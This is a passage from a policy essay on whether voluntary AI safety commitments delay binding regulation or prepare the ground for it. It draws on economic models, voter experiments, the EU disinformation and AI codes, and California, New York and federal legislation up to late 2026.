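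A bank inspector also has the backing of a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business. METR can publish a critical report, but neither company has given an evaluator the power to delay a release or stop a training run. According to Mowshowitz, none of OpenAI's four projects examines whether the company follows its own safety commitments. A rival would still have to take OpenAI's word that it was keeping a promise to pause.

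## Do voluntary commitments delay binding law or prepare it?

A single voluntary code can delay a binding law for some years and then provide the text for it. Critics suspect that companies make voluntary commitments to keep legislatures from giving regulators a power that no outside evaluator has, which is to order OpenAI or Anthropic to stop training a model. Defenders see the same commitments as a first draft of the law.

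### How a modest promise can hold off a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models an industry whose pollution harms the public. Getting a law passed is expensive for voters, who must organise and then out-argue the industry's lobbyists. The companies move first, cutting pollution just enough that the further cut from a law would no longer be worth the cost of campaigning for it.

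Suppose a law would cut pollution by 10 tonnes, and each tonne is worth 3 to voters. Campaigning for the law costs them 12 and has an 80% chance of success. If companies do nothing, the campaign has an expected benefit of 24, so voters campaign and gain 12 on average after costs. If companies first cut 5 tonnes voluntarily, voters gain 15 without a campaign. The law would then cut only the other 5 tonnes, also worth 15, and an 80% chance of gaining 15 is worth 12. That is no more than the campaign costs, so voters don't campaign.

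The voters are better off in this example, with 15 instead of 12, because they avoid the cost of the campaign and the risk of losing it. The companies also gain, since they cut 5 tonnes instead of an expected 8 and don't have to lobby. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett set out the conditions under which both sides gain.

The air is dirtier, though, because emissions fall by 5 tonnes instead of an expected 8. Someone who lives beside a plant and would never have joined the campaign is therefore worse off. The companies can also offer less where organising is harder. If the campaign cost 20, a cut of 1.7 tonnes would be enough to prevent it. Nobody knows in advance whom a future AI model might harm, so those people are presumably harder to organise.

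In the model, companies can't reverse their pollution cuts. That assumption is reasonable for equipment installed on a chimney, but not for a pledge, which a company can rewrite once campaigners stop applying pressure. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to pause after less than three years.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also found that companies reduced toxic releases more where more people belonged to conservation groups. They used this membership as a measure of regulatory threat. The finding supports the idea that companies respond to the threat, but it doesn't establish that the reductions prevented any law.

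*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a company, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator who can step in at any time. When the regulator is active, the company regulates itself to pre-empt public rules, and the activists keep up their boycott to make those rules more likely. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

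### Do voluntary promises lower support for regulation?

Pre-emption works in these models only if voluntary action makes people less willing to press for a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this in experiments with voters, government officials and activists, who took part with the help of Audubon, a bird conservation group. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined.

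The results for activists and officials matter most, because few ordinary voters lobby for a law on insecticides. Extending a code to competitors reduces free riding, but people may also be most easily persuaded that a law is unnecessary when the whole industry has joined.

Later experiments found much less. Kim, Macey and Underhill (*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, 2023) ran two randomised studies with more than 2,800 people, chosen to resemble the US population. They published their plans in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to pick the most striking result afterwards.

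In the first study, learning about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no statistically significant effect on participants' support for bottle deposit laws. It improved their opinion of the company but did not make the company better able to persuade them to support or oppose a law.

The second study was about insecticides that harm bees, the subject on which Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to limit these chemicals, with an endorsement from the campaign group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100 when Kim and colleagues compared separate groups, and by about 5 when they compared the same people before and after. People who read about Walmart were more likely to think the problem was already being solved, which was associated with lower support for a law. But they also expected less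 opposition from Walmart, which was associated with higher support, and the two reactions largely offset each other.

Kim and colleagues then repeated the earlier test in which a whole industry acts and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who showed they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, a drop of borderline statistical significance.

Voluntary commitments, then, probably do little to calm the general public. The more worrying possibility is that they delay binding law by influencing activists or officials, whom the newer studies didn't test. A company that has signed a White House pledge may find it easier to get a meeting with a senator, and an official who helped negotiate the pledge has a reason to call it a success.

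### From the disinformation code to the Digital Services Act

In the European Union, a voluntary commitment on disinformation eventually became a binding duty. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and advertising associations signed the Code of Practice on Disinformation in October 2018. Foo (2020) reported for Reuters that they did so to stave off heavier regulation.

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation had 15 commitments, on subjects such as political advertising and fake accounts, and each signatory chose which ones applied to it. Companies had to report on themselves every year and choose an outside organisation to review the reports. The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) credits the code with some definite changes. Before the European elections of May 2019, the main platforms for the first time labelled political advertisements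 in the EU and put them in searchable public libraries. Facebook's library recorded about 444,000 political advertisements, worth about €31.5 million, between March and September.

The libraries are good evidence that the code had an effect, because they were new and arrived just before an election for which the Commission was closely monitoring the companies. Other figures in the assessment are weaker evidence. Facebook disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, but would have disabled many of them without a code. Colliver (2020), in *Cracking the Code*, also found the most progress on political advertising, and thought the lack of enforcement badly limited the rest.

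The Commission attributed the shortcomings mainly to the code's self-regulatory nature. One shortcoming was the lack of relevant performance indicators, so nobody could tell whether people were seeing less disinformation. The media regulators who had monitored the code suggested that it might need a co-regulatory backstop, meaning a law to support it.

In December 2020 the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. The signatories of the Code of Practice on Disinformation replaced it with a longer version in 2022. The new code had 44 commitments, 128 measures and 34 signatories, according to Euronews (2024), but platforms still chose which parts to accept. Since 1 July 2025 the code has been part of the Act's framework. Following it in full may count as an appropriate way to reduce risk, and the independent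 audit that the largest platforms must undergo every year now covers the code, according to the European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025).

Twitter, now X, left the code in 2023 and was the only major platform that did not agree to the conversion. Google withdrew from the commitments on fact-checking in January 2025, just before they acquired legal weight. A company can accept a broad promise while it carries no consequences and drop it when an audit is about to begin. The problem of measurement also remained after the conversion. When the Commission and national regulators approved the code in 2025, they were still calling on signatories to implement "structural indicators" of disinformation.

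Advertising libraries began as a voluntary measure before an election, but the Act made them compulsory. X therefore still had to maintain one after leaving the code, and in December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million, partly because its library fell short of the Act's requirements.

The disinformation code took almost seven years to gain legal force. If the companies signed it to avoid regulation, they failed, though they may have delayed it. But the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act only 26 months after the first signatures, which is quick for a large European law. A direct ban on disinformation was also never likely, because most false statements are legal and governments are wary of policing them.

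### The EU code for general-purpose AI

For AI, the EU passed a binding law first and added a voluntary code afterwards. The AI Act of 2024 places broadly worded duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Code of Practice of July 2025 spells out how to meet those duties. Companies that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while those that don't sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate it in some other way.

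The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Much of the chapter resembles the companies' own frameworks. A signatory must define levels of risk, decide in advance which it will accept, test its models and protect their weights. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the code requires the company to send its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The company must also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

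Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. It promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they hadn't yet carried out all their commitments. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, test models itself, restrict a model's sale and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

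This gives the code a consequence for breach and an outside body that can question a company's own judgement, both of which the five voluntary AI texts lack. Meta declined the European code but must still obey the law, so it gave up only a convenient way to prove that it complies. Had it declined the White House commitments, it would have escaped them altogether. However, much of what companies send to the AI Office stays confidential, so the public may learn less from the European code than from the reports that companies publish voluntarily.

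### What three states took from company frameworks

California's SB 53 turns existing company practice into law more directly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. In the bill's findings, legislators noted that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but reported too inconsistently to protect the public. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

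| Voluntary promise | Duty for large developers under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework with thresholds (Seoul) | Publish a framework, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, and follow it |
| Report on major new models (White House) | Publish a report when releasing a new frontier model |
| Protect unreleased model weights (White House) | Describe that protection in the framework |
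| Publish changes and reasons (Seoul) | Publish material changes and a justification within 30 days |
| Explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part (Seoul) | State how far outside evaluators took part |
| No equivalent | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| No equivalent | Pay up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 does not include the most demanding voluntary promise, the Seoul pledge to stop work on a model that is too dangerous. The law requires a company to follow its own framework, but the company chooses what the framework requires and may weaken it by publishing a justification. The law may even encourage cautious wording, since a company that promises less has fewer commitments it could violate.

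The best argument that voluntary commitments prepare binding law is that they give companies that keep them a reason to want their competitors bound, and give legislators evidence that the duties are feasible. Anthropic, for example, endorsed SB 53 on the ground that it would formalise what leading developers already did. Such a company can comply at little cost, while rivals that skipped the work have to catch up.

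The evidence from New York is more ambiguous. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December, and the final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, instead follows California in requiring developers to publish frameworks. It is stricter than California's law on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The frameworks that companies already had may have helped a law requiring them to pass, while also making it harder to pass a law with further requirements.

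Illinois' SB 315 goes further on verification by requiring annual audits from 2028. California's legislators considered audits for SB 53 but dropped them. If auditors check only whether a company follows its own framework, the company still decides how strict the standard is, as with the chemical industry's certificates.

### The federal government in late 2026

Federal policy has already moved once from voluntary commitments to a binding requirement and back. In October 2023, three months after the first White House commitments, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

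Trump's administration has since worked mainly to restrain the states. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

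On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Within days, Trump rejected AI guardrails, saying the only one the country needed was a strong and smart president. The White House Accord followed on 29 September, but it is voluntary, so federal law still requires less of frontier developers than California does.

A company that calls for national rules may still want weak ones. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group of technology companies, argues for "a harmonized national approach" because different state rules are expensive to follow. A weak federal law that overrode state laws would give companies a single set of rules and remove the duties in California, New York and Illinois.

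The dispute over the FRONTIER Act, the main bill in the House of Representatives, is about this point. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft in June that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bill they introduced in July would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). He plans to reintroduce his own bill, which would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

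In return, the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The 3 November elections changed the bill's prospects. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

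She will probably need Republicans anyway. Democrats hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed the bill and everyone voted, Congress would need 290 representatives and 67 senators to override him, so even a united Democratic party would be up to 31 votes short in the House and 11 in the Senate.

The Accord does not seem to have reassured voters, who voted five weeks after it was signed. That fits the small effects Kim and colleagues found. However, the exit poll also asked about data centres, and months of news about AI agents breaking into computer systems could easily have outweighed any reassurance. The Accord may matter more in Washington, where a president who opposes regulation can point to it as an alternative.

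### What would count as evidence of delay?

To show that a commitment delayed a law, a researcher would first have to identify a law that was close to passing. The White House commitments of 2023 do not meet this condition, because Congress had no frontier AI safety bill near a final vote. The researcher would then have to find out why the law stalled. Useful evidence would include statements by legislators who cited the commitment when they changed their votes, or company documents that described it as a way to stop the bill.

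California's SB 1047, which legislators passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety protocols, keep the ability to shut models down and hire outside auditors. Governor Newsom vetoed it four months after the Seoul summit, where AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments. SB 53, which replaced it a year later, requires less. The timing fits the theory that voluntary commitments delay binding law. But several large developers had lobbied hard against SB 1047, and Newsom said he objected because it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. Without evidence that the voluntary commitments swayed him, ordinary lobbying explains the veto just as well.

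European car emissions are a better-documented precedent. In 1998 manufacturers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, from about 186 in 1995, and the Commission held off on legislation. The average in 2008 was about 154. In 2009 the EU set a binding limit of 130 grams, with fines for every gram above it, and by 2013 the average had fallen to about 127. The yearly decline roughly doubled, from 2.5 grams to more than 5. Some of the faster decline came from the recession and from cars that did better in official tests than on the road. The promise still probably delayed faster progress in Europe by several years, but it also left a target and a system of measurement that the law could use.

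A researcher could also compare states. If those whose officials had relied on voluntary commitments passed AI laws later than other similar states, or passed weaker ones, that would support the claim that such commitments delay binding law. Three state laws are too few for this comparison, and all three borrow from the same frameworks.

The evidence that voluntary commitments prepare binding law is stronger than the evidence that they delay it, but it is also easier to collect. When a legislature borrows from a voluntary code, anyone can compare the two texts, whereas a bill that nobody introduced leaves no record. The FRONTIER Act may provide a fairer test in 2027. If it fails and the members who vote against it cite the Accord as their reason, critics will have the direct evidence of delay they now lack.
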